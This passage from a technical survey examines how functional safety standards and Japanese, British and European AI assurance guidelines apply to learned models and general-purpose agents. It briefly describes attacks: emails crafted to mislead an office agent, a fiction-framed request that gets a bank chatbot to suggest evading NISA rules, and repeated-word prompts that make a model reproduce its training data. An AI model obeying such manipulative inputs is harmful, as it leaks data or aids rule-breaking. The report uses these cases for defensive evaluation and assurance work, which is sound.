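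Khlaaf argues that methods built for random hardware failures do not suit learned models, because they presuppose parts with known functions and measured failure rates, and a learned model has neither. She criticises AI researchers for borrowing failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. Engineers using this method look for defects in single components and miss harm that arises from the behaviour of the whole system. They also cannot identify the design flaw behind the failures from a failure rate. She recommends system-level risk assessment instead, as in the US military standard MIL-STD-882E.

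Both sides have a point, because a failure can be systematic and still have a probability. A detector with fixed weights that misses people under umbrellas has a systematic flaw, since it will miss the same image every time. But people carry umbrellas with some regularity, so engineers can estimate how often the detector will miss someone over many journeys. The estimate holds only for that mixture of weather and streets. Braband and Schäbe accept this condition and require every copy of the system to work in surroundings similar to those in which it learned. An office agent does not meet this condition, especially when someone sends it emails designed to mislead it. The attacker looks for an input that makes the agent fail and then uses it repeatedly, so a failure rate measured on ordinary emails no longer applies.

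Even where the statistics are sound, AI models fall far short of the targets. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the railway hazard rates with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The two figures have different units, but a rough conversion is possible. A detector that examines 10 images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and at 99% accuracy 360 of them are wrong. Most of those errors would be harmless, and a system that combines successive images would correct many of them. But a SIL 4 function is allowed less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, adds that specialists still disagree about whether to accept statistical evidence for safety-related software at all.

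### Development methods that survive

The other way to earn a level is through careful development. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) counted how many of the 83 software methods in ISO 26262, from coding guidelines to fault tolerance, carry over to machine learning. They identified two obstacles, which are that machine learning usually lacks a complete specification and that people cannot read the logic of a trained neural network.

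They then calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing each obstacle would leave usable. "Verification" here means checking a design against its requirements, for instance by inspecting it. They counted a highly recommended method twice as much as a recommended one and averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
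|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Salay and Czarnecki did not score the case in which both are missing, which is the usual one for a general-purpose model. Their figures still give an upper limit for it. A method must work despite both obstacles, so at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods can remain usable.

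They consider verification and testing the core of safety assurance, so losses on this scale are serious. Like the National Academies, they hold that training examples cannot replace the missing specification, and add that a training set may contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety. They propose partial specifications as a remedy. Engineers may be unable to define a pedestrian, but they can write down some things that must be true of one. This works for an object that everybody can recognise, but it is harder for a task such as "settle the invoice dispute", where two competent accountants might disagree about the right outcome.

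Others would write new tables. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, describes one option, which is to define the development steps for a particular kind of AI and then list the safety measures that each SIL requires at each step. At any given SIL, the new measures should be as effective for AI as the traditional ones are for programmed software. This condition is demanding because the traditional tables draw on long experience with programmed safety systems, and no comparable record exists for methods of training neural networks.

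Diemert and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, propose adjusting the level itself. They combine the SIL from the hazard analysis with a rating of the AI task's complexity, based on how varied the inputs are and how open-ended the correct output is. Developers use the resulting "AI-SIL" to select development methods, so reading a gauge and interpreting a street scene call for different amounts of evidence even when the danger is the same. A model that accepts any text and may reply in many acceptable ways would presumably rate near the top for complexity. But the calculation still needs an ordinary SIL, so it can't begin until someone has identified a hazard and a function.

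The British engineering body IET is more cautious in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). It finds that the methods used to build AI differ so much from those in the safety standards that developers will need other kinds of safety argument to close the gap.

### Harm when nothing has malfunctioned

Functional safety standards deal with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, but a learned model can cause an accident while working exactly as its developers built it. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the vehicle's sensors detected her, but that its software kept changing how it classified her during the last five seconds before the collision.

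The automotive industry wrote a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards caused by foreseeable misuse and by the limits of sensors and algorithms, including machine learning. Engineers look for conditions that might expose a limitation, such as low sun or an unusual object, build them into test scenarios, and test the vehicle on tracks and roads. If the remaining risk is too high, they can improve the function or restrict when the driver may use it.

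ISO 21448 describes the errors of a learned model much better than the language of faults does. It also suits an office agent that sends a file to the wrong person because two employees have similar names. But it provides no substitute for a SIL. Salay and Czarnecki, writing about a draft of the standard, point out that it applies to hazard analysis and vehicle testing and sets no requirements for developing the software. Engineers must also know what the function is meant to do and where, because they have to imagine the conditions in which it would fall short.

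### Where a general-purpose model falls in TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report that offers guidance but contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. It sorts uses of AI along two axes. The first is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does in relation to a safety function. The right-hand column below adds invented examples.

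| Usage level | Role of the AI | A general-purpose model in this role |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, where automated decisions are possible | Decides when to shut down a reactor |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without automated decisions | Flags sensors that may be faulty |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can take automated decisions | Writes the code of the shutdown |
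| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that takes no automated decisions | Drafts a diagnostic display |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Runs the plant, changing how often the shutdown must act |
| D | Is separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | Writes shift reports on an isolated computer |

The second axis is the technology class. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards. In class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary safety properties. In class III, no such methods are known. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reproduces the text of TR 5469 as a national standard, classifies the parts of a neural network separately. The software libraries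 that run it may be class I, while the deep learning model is more likely class II or III. For every usage level except D, the classification also assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service.

The same general-purpose model could fall in any row of the table, depending on how it is used. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn written safety rules for robots into conditions that a computer can check. Two parallel sets of hardware then apply the conditions. If the model produces the conditions before the robot starts and engineers review them, this looks like level B. Connecting the same model to the robot's emergency stop would make it A1. The model's developer cannot choose the row because they don't know what customers will build.

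The developer cannot determine a model's class either. TR 5469 tells engineers to select the required safety properties for each application, and a technology belongs in class II only if methods exist to achieve those properties. A model that translates safety rules for expert review might be in class II, since an engineer can compare each condition with the rule it came from. A model that decides on its own when to stop a reactor seems to belong in class III at present.

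The scheme was also criticised in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, which Steimers and Bömer wrote for KAN, a German workplace-safety commission. They objected that a draft of the report defined the classes by compliance with safety standards, when the report was being written because those standards did not address AI. They also objected that the usage levels do not reflect how dangerous the application is. The published version kept both axes, so an AI that stops a conveyor belt and one that stops a reactor can fall in the same cell.

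Ladkin objects to the architecture assumed in TR 5469, which he reads as treating an AI component as a store of knowledge that produces predictions. He contrasts this with an experimental NASA aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls and continually received the results through sensors. The published report words the relevant clause differently from the passage he quotes, but it still gives prediction as its example of an output. Ladkin excludes language models from his paper, but his objection also applies to language-model agents, because an agent sends a message, reads the reply and uses it to choose its next action.

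A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British body, lists the series as applying to all types of AI technology, with specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Since the new series will work alongside IEC 61508, engineers will still have to derive the SIL from a hazard analysis.

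### A SIL for the office agent

Suppose a company wants a SIL for its office agent. IEC 61508 defines harm as physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. An agent that reveals everyone's salary has caused none of these. If the company's hazard analysis finds no risk of these harms, the agent needs no SIL under the standard. The agent may still be unsafe to use, because the standard was not written for dangers such as disclosing salaries.

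The company could stretch the definition of harm to include the disclosure of confidential files. Its specialists could then treat email as a flow, like gas in a pipe, and apply the guide word "other than" to find the case in which a file reaches someone other than the intended recipient. They would find some hazards this way, but they could not finish the list, because an employee may later ask the agent to do something that nobody considered at the workshop.

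The calculation can proceed for a single named hazard. Suppose the company expects one serious disclosure every two years and will tolerate one every 100 years. It must then reduce the risk by a factor of 50, so it needs a safety function that fails on no more than one demand in 50. That is a failure probability of at most 0.02, which corresponds to SIL 1. Engineers could build this function as a filter that blocks any file marked confidential from being sent to an unapproved address. An assessor can test the filter because its function is definite. The model has no SIL in this design. It is treated as the control system whose mistakes the filter must catch, and it is given no credit for preventing disclosures that it causes.

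Even here, the figure of one disclosure every two years is shaky. The plant engineers took the frequency of valve failures from operating experience with similar valves, but the company would have to measure the agent's mistakes on its own mix of tasks, and again after every new version of the model. Raza and colleagues suggest that an agent's rate of unsafe actions, and tests of whether it asks for confirmation and can be interrupted, could supply evidence for a functional safety analysis. Such measurements would improve the estimate, as long as employees kept giving the agent the same kinds of work.

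Suppose the company removes the filter and relies on the model alone to prevent disclosures. The model acts all day, so the right-hand column of the SIL table applies. One failure in 100 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is again SIL 1. The obstacle at this level is the written specification, not the disputed row on AI. Under CASS, the plan for validating the software should state the required inputs, the anticipated outputs and the pass criteria. The company would have to say in advance which files may go to whom in every kind of request, and if it could do that, it could put the same rules into the filter.

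CASS requires developers to treat all the software as safety-related unless they can show that its other functions cannot disturb the safety function, and it calls for the safety-related part to be as small as practicable. In a conventional controller, engineers can isolate a few hundred lines of shutdown logic. TR 5469 lists the impossibility of separating particular behaviours as one of the problems of verifying AI. The weights used to classify a file as confidential are also used to translate letters and summarise meetings, so the whole model would have to achieve the systematic capability that this one function needs.

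## What do machine-learning quality guidebooks assure, and what changed with generative models?

Engineers compiled the method tables in IEC 61508 for programmed software, so developers who train a model need other guidance. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) published the first edition of an early guidebook in 2020. The English version of the second edition, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), is voluntary. AIST wrote it so that companies that order or build products with machine learning could agree on a quality level in a contract, and hoped that outside assessors would also use it. The guideline covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers. A fourth edition followed in Japanese in December 2023, according to AIST's web page on the guideline.

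### From the road to the training images

The guideline distinguishes three kinds of quality. Quality in use is the quality of the whole system as its users experience it. External quality is what the system needs from one of its components. Internal quality covers the properties that developers can measure or manage while building that component. AIST assesses both external and internal quality at component level. Developers improve the internal qualities to achieve the external quality, which helps the system achieve quality in use.

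AIST gives the example of a self-driving car, which should avoid collisions in all the conditions in which people may drive it. Its object recogniser must therefore identify objects correctly in any weather and at any time of day, so the developers need training data that covers those conditions.

The 2022 edition names three external qualities: safety, usefulness (which AIST calls AI performance) and fairness. *Quality Management for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Oiwa, who leads the AIST project, adds privacy and security. Programmers of an ordinary component seldom deal with such qualities directly, because the system's designers have already turned them into a specification for the programmers to follow. People who train a model have no specification that detailed, so they have to work on safety and fairness themselves.

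In this chain, the step from internal to external quality is weak. AIST assumes that external quality generally can't be quantified well enough, so it infers external quality from the internal qualities. A buyer who learns that a detector meets a certain safety level therefore knows that its developers did certain work on the data and the model, but not how many pedestrians it will miss in 1,000 hours of driving. The claim resembles a systematic capability under IEC 61508, which also expresses confidence in methods, but the methods for machine learning have a much shorter record.

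### Choosing a safety level

The guideline has seven AI safety levels (AISLs): 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The top four correspond roughly to the four SILs. The other three subdivide the cases for which IEC 61508 would require no SIL, because many IT services and smart devices can cause only minor damage. Developers choose a level by considering how severe the harm could be and whether a person could prevent it:

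| Worst expected harm | Nobody can avoid it | A person monitoring the system can avoid it | A person must check or act every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several deaths at once | Use IEC 61508 | Use IEC 61508 | Use IEC 61508 |
| Death or injury of one person | Use IEC 61508 | Use IEC 61508 | Use IEC 61508 |
| Injury with lasting disability | Use IEC 61508 | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Serious injury | Use IEC 61508 | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
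| Slight injury | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Slight injury that the victim can easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| None | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

Where the table refers to IEC 61508, engineers carry out a hazard analysis under that standard or its equivalent for their industry. They then convert the component's SIL into the AISL with the same number. AIST does not expect anyone to assign AISL 3 or 4 directly to a learned component. If the analysis gives either level, the designers should redesign the system to rely less on the model.

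The level can change during a product's life. A company might only have to meet a lower level for a trial with a human supervisor, then have to meet a higher one before removing the supervisor.

A second table covers economic harm, so it gives the office agent a level, which IEC 61508 could not. Suppose the company regards a leak of everyone's salary as "considerable" damage. The agent would need AISL 2 if nobody could prevent the leak, AISL 1 if a person monitoring the agent could prevent it, and AISL 0.2 if a person had to approve every email. For damage that threatens the company's survival, the agent would need AISL 4 if nobody could prevent it and AISL 2 if a person had to approve every action. But the rest of the guideline assumes a model trained for a known task, so the company could assign a level but would have no way to show that the agent's model meets it.

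### Nine internal qualities for one detector

A pedestrian detector's failure could kill someone, so its developers must start with IEC 61508 or the equivalent standard for cars. Suppose the analysis requires the equivalent of SIL 3 for detecting people in the car's path, and the first design relies only on a camera and a learned detector. This would give the detector AISL 3, which is higher than AIST expects for a learned component. The manufacturer therefore adds a radar with conventional software and shows that the two systems are unlikely to miss the same person. Because safety no longer depends on the camera detector alone, a new analysis assigns it AISL 2.

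The AISL determines how demanding the goals are for nine internal qualities. For the detector, they lead to questions such as these:

| Internal quality | Question for the detector's developers |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency of problem domain analysis | Have we listed the ways in which the road scene can vary? |
| Coverage of distinguished problem cases | Which combinations of these must the detector handle? |
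| Coverage of datasets | Do we have enough images of each combination? |
| Uniformity of datasets | Do the images reflect how often each situation occurs? |
| Adequacy of data | Are the individual images suitable and the labels right? |
| Correctness of trained models | Does the detector give the right answers on the prepared data? |
| Stability of trained models | Does it still work on images that differ from that data? |
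| Reliability of underlying software | Does the ordinary software that trains and runs the model work? |
| Maintainability of quality in operation | Can we keep up the quality as the roads change? |

The first two questions produce a grid. For a component that recognises traffic lights, AIST lists three signals, two times of day and six kinds of weather, which make 36 situations, and warns that the list is incomplete. A similar list for the pedestrian detector might have two times of day, six kinds of weather, four types of pedestrian and three degrees of concealment:

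2 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 144 situations

With 200 test images for each situation, the developers need 28,800 images. These include 200 images of half-hidden wheelchair users in fog at night, which someone has to find or stage.

Coverage and uniformity also conflict. If a situation makes up one encounter in 10,000, a natural sample of 28,800 images will contain about three examples of it. The developers can add 197 more, but then the dataset no longer reflects ordinary traffic, and the detector's average score on it is a poor estimate of how the detector performs there. AIST leaves the balance between coverage and uniformity to each component's requirements.

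All this work depends on the first row of the table. If nobody thought of umbrellas, the grid has no cell for them, and the detector can pass every test yet fail to detect people carrying umbrellas.

### When one repair undoes another

Safety engineers usually list the risks, assign a countermeasure to each, and then build and test the countermeasures independently. Many ISO and IEC standards reflect this approach. Oiwa argues that it works badly for machine learning because adding training data for a risk does not guarantee that the model will handle that risk, and because treating a newly discovered risk will often invalidate the countermeasures for other risks.

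In a hypothetical example, the detector misses 8% of people with umbrellas and 2% of cyclists. After the developers add 5,000 images of umbrellas and retrain it, it misses only 3% of people with umbrellas but 4% of cyclists. Training adjusts the same weights for every kind of pedestrian, so the developers cannot confine the change to umbrellas. They have to test all 144 situations again, plus the new ones with umbrellas, and may have to repeat this after the next repair.

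Repairs to ordinary software also break things that used to work, but programmers can limit the damage by keeping parts of a program separate. Oiwa concludes that learned systems are not well aligned with existing industrial standards and certification systems. Oiwa offers no experiment, so the argument does not establish how often one repair undoes another. It is still a strong reason to distrust a certificate based on adding up separate fixes.

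Oiwa's proposed remedy is to design the dataset first, so that it represents the whole problem, and to use that design as the standard for every later step. Developers check the data against the design, then check the trained model separately, because even a very good dataset does not guarantee a good model. They also keep monitoring the model in use. For the pedestrian detector, this means scoring every retrained version on the whole grid. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do the same, because no grid covers all the model's uses. If the developer retrains the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, the office agent may also start to handle invoices differently, and the company will find out only by testing it on invoices again.

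### Starting from the component's job

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a different method, developed at the University of York, which has no levels. It starts from a learned component's job in a particular system and ends with a safety case for that component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment, and engineers return to earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem.

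Before the first stage can begin, engineers need the safety requirements of the whole system, a description of its surroundings, its architecture, and the role of the learned component within it. The safety requirements must include the risk that the owners are prepared to accept. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate what follows with a car that approaches a pedestrian crossing:

1. When the car is 50 metres away, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions.
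2. A vision model draws boxes on images, so engineers translate the requirement into boxes. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.
3. They add performance figures. For example, the model must place the specified feature within 5 pixels of its actual position and detect the presence of a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
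4. They add requirements for robustness. The model must perform as required across a defined range of lighting and identify people whatever their pose.
5. They derive requirements for the data. The images must come from a camera positioned as it will be on the car, and must include sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and urban street lighting.

Labellers also need a shared rule, because if a pedestrian is partly hidden, one might mark the centre of the body and another the nearest foot. Hawkins and colleagues suggest recording the part of the pedestrian closest to the roadway. They cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists agreed on the labels through discussion instead of by majority vote.

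An assessor can trace each of these numbers to a danger at the crossing. This is an advantage over a general accuracy score, which treats all errors alike. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, but each counts as one error.

Translating requirements about roads into requirements about pixels is the difficult part. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements that engineers can test. They find it very hard to write a credible set of requirements for an open environment, let alone a complete one. Their method also assumes that the system-level requirements are right and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole system. Nobody can tell from the model alone whether an accuracy of 0.93 is adequate. It may be adequate if the car examines many successive images and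 has a radar, but it could be dangerously low if one missed image leads to a collision.

AMLAS focuses on supervised learning that finishes before deployment. An integrator building a product on a general-purpose model could use its first stages, because the integrator knows what the product is for. The model's developer cannot complete even the first stage without choosing a system for the model to be used in.

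### From the model to the system around it

AIST's *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (Generative AI Quality Management Guideline, May 2025) notes that the earlier guideline relied on developers who understood the final use of their model and could set quality goals for it. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this.

AIST therefore assesses the system that uses the model. One reason is that most companies buy a finished model and can do little to change it. The other is that very few qualities are necessary for every possible use, so a model could have all of them and still be unsuitable for a particular use. A system has a definite purpose, so its developers can work out in detail which qualities it needs.

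A bare model's good score on a fairness test may not carry over to the product built on it. Public bias tests cover stereotypes that researchers selected in advance. AIST reports that a model may answer a general question acceptably, such as whether men or women should do the housework, but give more objectionable answers to slightly different business questions, such as whether a man or a woman should submit a certain document. Safety also depends on the use, since a product for specialists may need to produce material that would be harmful in a product for children.

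The 2025 guideline also changes what external and internal quality describe, from the trained model in the 2022 guideline to the software outside it. This software includes the filters on input and output, the component that searches company files, the connections to other services, and the user interface. AIST also includes the standing instructions in the prompt in its quality checks, although they are only text. The model is now a bought-in part whose behaviour is largely unknown. The integrator has to draw out the functions that the product needs, discourage the others, and block the results of any that still occur, which AIST compares to taming a wild horse at a rodeo.

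AIST uses the quality characteristics of SQuaRE, the family of standards that includes ISO 25010, as a checklist of what to check, but leaves out their numerical measures. The checklist has ten characteristics, including security, privacy and maintainability, but no levels like the AISLs. Integrators select the characteristics that matter for their product.

Some entries exist because of how generative models work. Output consistency, for example, means that a system gives consistent answers when it receives the same input repeatedly. Most ordinary programs do this automatically, but a language model may not, because it chooses its output partly by chance. AIST also cites research in which asking a model to repeat one word fragment hundreds of times often made it stop and start reproducing its training data.

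The new approach partly restores the written specification. A supervised model's training data served as an implicit specification, but nobody collected a general-purpose model's training data for the product. AIST therefore returns to the product's functional requirements, as in ordinary software. An assessor can check these one by one, as with the ten functions of the meeting product.

Specifying the input is harder. The software for a pressure trip receives a number within a known range, whereas a user can type anything into a generative model. AIST considers it difficult to define strictly which prompts will cause trouble, so the restrictions integrators place on users tend to be general and abstract. It advises integrators to base the instructions for use on the particular product's specification and to monitor the product in operation as far as the technology allows.

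Evidence about such a system is also no longer valid once the integrator replaces the model, because the same prompt can produce different behaviour even in two models from the same series. AIST therefore treats the model, the prompt and the output filter as a set, and asks integrators who replace the model to re-evaluate the product, starting with whether it still meets its functional requirements.

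*先端AIの品質マネジメントについての今後の展望* (Oiwa and Konishi, 2025), a talk on the future of quality management for advanced AI, reduces the guideline to three messages: the use determines the quality goals, integrators should build in quality outside the model, and they should choose a model whose maker discloses suitable information. An integrator who follows this advice can gather evidence for a product, but the model's developer gets nothing comparable to an AISL for the model.

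### A general model with one fixed task

The older guideline still applies in one case, when an integrator uses a general-purpose model to build a system that only classifies or predicts. For such a system, AIST recommends using the newer guideline to make the model perform the task, and the older one, unchanged, to design the test data and run the tests.

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort incoming emails into invoices, complaints and everything else. The developers can list the ways the emails vary, which might be four languages and two formats, typed and scanned. With the three categories, that makes 24 combinations, and the developers can collect labelled examples of each. A few lines of ordinary code can reject any output other than the three labels. The company can then measure how often the model confuses a complaint with an invoice, much as it would for a model trained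 only to sort email.

This comes closer to component-level assurance than anything else AIST offers for general-purpose models. The results apply to one version of the model, with one prompt, on the company's kind of mail. They don't show how well the same model can answer the complaints. An outsider may also send an email written to fool the sorter, and the tests cover this only if the developers included such emails.

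### When nobody can define the right answer

Most products built on generative models do more than classify inputs. According to the AI Quality Management Initiative's *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a casebook from a Japanese working group, the basic problem with language models is that nobody can define how they ought to behave. Lists of evaluation criteria do not solve this problem. The casebook mentions QA4AI, another Japanese guideline on AI quality, as one of many documents with such lists, and notes that the lists include accuracy alongside matters such as ethics, which are extremely hard to quantify.

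The right criteria also vary between products. A fortune-telling chatbot should give vague answers that customers can interpret in several ways, which would be a fault in most other products. Experts in the business can help set the criteria, but their standards shift as they grade more answers and discover what matters to them. The AI Quality Management Initiative therefore recommends that they write down their criteria and keep revising them.

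One example is an invented bank chatbot whose answers are based on real model output. It advises customers on NISA, a Japanese tax-free investment scheme that allows each person only one account. A customer claims to be writing a comic and asks for plausible ways a character might try to open several accounts. The chatbot suggests some. The evaluators then use another language model to rate the answer's relevance to the question, and it gives full marks because the answer does what the customer asked.

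Next, the evaluators give the judge the scheme's rules and an instruction that a bank must not suggest forbidden conduct, even in fiction. The same answer now scores zero. When they add this guidance to the chatbot's instructions, the chatbot refuses the request and explains why. One example cannot establish how reliable such a judge is, and the casebook recommends checking it against a few hundred answers that experts have marked. But the example does show that an answer can pass a general measure of quality even though the business would reject it, and here the failure became visible only after someone had written a requirement for this product.

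Continuous checking can also be too slow to cover every answer. If the judge takes 10 seconds per answer, it can assess 8,640 answers a day without parallel processing, while a large company may log tens of thousands. The AI Quality Management Initiative suggests applying simple rules, such as searches for telephone numbers, to every answer and sending only selected conversations to the judge.

### What the guidelines ask of agents

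AIST describes an agent as a system that makes a user's goal more precise, plans operations to achieve it, carries them out through external services, and revises the plan as results arrive. An agent's developers must ensure that its planning and its coordination of services work as expected, in addition to everything they would check in a simpler product.

The 2025 guideline has several requirements that suit the office agent. One is progress: the agent must not halt unexpectedly or repeat the same steps forever, and testers must confirm it produces a result. Another is controllability, because AIST warns that agents can do more than their users intended and, in extreme cases, run out of control. People outside the system must therefore be able to change what the agent is doing or stop it in an emergency, and the agent should be able to resume from a stable state afterwards. The AI Quality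 Management Initiative adds that logs must record what each tool received and returned, as well as what the model wrote, for later investigation.

An assessor can test all of this without a complete list of the agent's tasks, but an agent could pass these tests and still pay the wrong invoice. To judge the plan itself, the assessor needs to know what the manager wanted and which actions the company's rules allowed.

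Oiwa and Konishi, researchers at AIST, doubt that guidelines written in the usual way can keep up with the technology. They estimate that engineers working on earlier generations of software had at least ten years between the time a technology took shape and the time its problems became large, while those working on machine learning had six or seven. With generative AI, the researchers had to keep rewriting the guideline as the technology changed, and they expect guidance on future AI to arrive too late. They propose forecasting risks five to seven years ahead and preparing provisional guidance before the technology exists. In their talk, they also announced a workshop in August 2025 to outline a guideline on agents.

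AIST's *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), published in March 2026, deals with models that take in images and text and produce text. It excludes systems that act autonomously in repeated steps or change anything in the outside world. It does introduce a new scale with four levels, which describe how well a system must match what is in a picture with what is in a text:

- Level 1 concerns whether an object is present and what kind of object it is, such as a car or a bicycle.
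- Level 2 concerns which property belongs to which object. In a picture of a red car and a white house, the system must not describe a red house.
- Level 3 concerns relations, such as whether the desk is to the man's right.
- Level 4 concerns abstract judgement, such as whether a crowd is rioting or enjoying a festival.

These levels grade the depth of a task, not how dangerous a failure would be or how often failures may occur. A system that only has to detect a person on a railway line needs Level 1, even though its failure could kill someone, whereas writing a caption about the mood of a party needs Level 4 and endangers nobody. A developer would therefore have to choose the safety requirements separately from the task's depth.

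The scale helps developers limit what a product has to do. AIST tells them to choose the lowest level that the job requires, and to use Level 4 only when they cannot avoid abstract judgement. In its online shop example, the system drafts product descriptions from photographs, which mainly takes Levels 1 and 2, and an employee adds facts that the picture cannot show, such as the material. A bridge inspection system needs Levels 1 and 2 to help a new inspector notice and name cracks. It needs Levels 2 and 3, and sometimes abstract judgement as well, to help a chief engineer decide which repairs are urgent.

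As in the generative guideline, the final pass-or-fail judgment applies to the system. The advice on updates also supports Oiwa's argument about repairs. Some of these models join an image encoder to a language model through a small connecting layer, which developers can retrain without changing the rest. AIST warns that such a change looks local but directly affects how well the system matches properties and relations, and it advises developers to plan a new round of tests for every change.

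## Where does specifying a domain of operation break down for general agents?

Before engineers collect data for a learned component, AIST and the developers of AMLAS want them to describe the conditions it will meet. An automated car's operational design domain (ODD) is one such description. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) quote the definition from SAE J3016, the industry's vocabulary for driving automation. It covers the environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

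### A domain for a motorway pilot

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a car that drives itself on motorways. Its engineers might write the following domain (the limits are invented):

| Attribute | Limit | How the car can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Motorways with a central barrier that are on the manufacturer's map | Satellite position |
| Speed | Up to 130 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Weather | Dry or wet, no snow or ice, at least 150 metres of visibility | Rain sensor, thermometer, camera |
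| Other traffic | Motor vehicles only, no roadworks | Camera, radar, traffic reports |

Some limits depend on others. Suppose the car needs half a second to react, and that braking takes 6 metres per second off its speed every second on a dry road and 4 on a wet one. If v is the speed in metres per second and a is the braking rate, the car stops in

v/2 + v²/(2a) metres

At 130 km/h, the car needs 127 metres to stop on a dry road and 181 on a wet one. The domain guarantees only 150 metres of visibility, so the engineers must lower the limit on wet roads to about 117 km/h.

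Once the limits are set, the engineers know that they need recordings of wet motorways at up to 117 km/h but none of roundabouts. They test hardest near the limits, for example with exactly 150 metres of visibility. On the road, the car compares its sensor readings with the table and prompts the driver to take over before it crosses a limit.

A smaller domain also reduces what the manufacturer has to prove. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, this holds only if the car can tell whether it is inside its domain and the manufacturer shows that it does so accurately enough. In the table above, the checks on speed and position are straightforward, but the check for roadworks is weaker because it relies partly on a learned camera system that may not recognise an unusual set of cones.

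### The landing camera

In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks companies to specify two domains of operation. One covers the whole system, and the other covers the learned component and adds conditions that matter only to that component, such as the brightness of a camera image or the blur caused by vibration. Engineers trace each of the component's conditions to the corresponding system condition, if there is one. They may set narrower limits for the component, for instance by allowing a camera to guide the pilot only in better weather than the aircraft can handle. Occasionally they train the component on a wider range of conditions than it will meet, because this improves its performance.

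One of EASA's examples is a visual landing system from the company Daedalean for light aircraft landing on hard runways, by day and in good visibility. A neural network finds the runway in pictures from a single forward-looking camera, and other software works out how far the aircraft has strayed from its approach path. The system shows the result to the pilot on a display but doesn't steer the aircraft.

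This domain determines which pictures the developers collect. They can leave out night landings and grass strips, but they need pictures of hard runways in all the conditions the domain permits. EASA considers a correct and complete domain a prerequisite for good data, so it wants experts to review the list of conditions, their ranges and how they depend on one another. The developers then check that the training and test pictures cover the domain and represent it fairly.

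The domain is also used for checks during flight. EASA asks for a system that can monitor whether its inputs stay inside the domain in both range and distribution, because conditions that are each permitted may still occur in a different mix than in the tests. The system should also monitor its outputs and its confidence in them, and it must be possible to record the results. Daedalean's design has separate functions that monitor the image, decide whether to show the guidance, and signal that the pilot should abandon the landing. Its engineers can compare the guidance with satellite positioning, or with the runway's radio landing system where there is one. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), a poster from the German aerospace centre DLR, describes the same kind of check as a comparison between operating conditions and the training data.

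Even in aviation, how to specify a domain is not fully worked out. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a whole system into a domain for its learned component.

EASA's 2024 guidance also has a deliberately narrow scope. It applies to models that stop learning before approval, and to systems in which a person can intervene in every decision or action. EASA left large language models for later consideration. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue for comment, which adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and operations without a person present. Three months later, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed language models among the emerging technologies it planned to discuss at a conference. It also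 suggested that authorities ask every applicant where the boundaries of the domain lie and what the system should not be used for, questions that Daedalean could answer in a few lines.

### A gap between the written domain and the learned one

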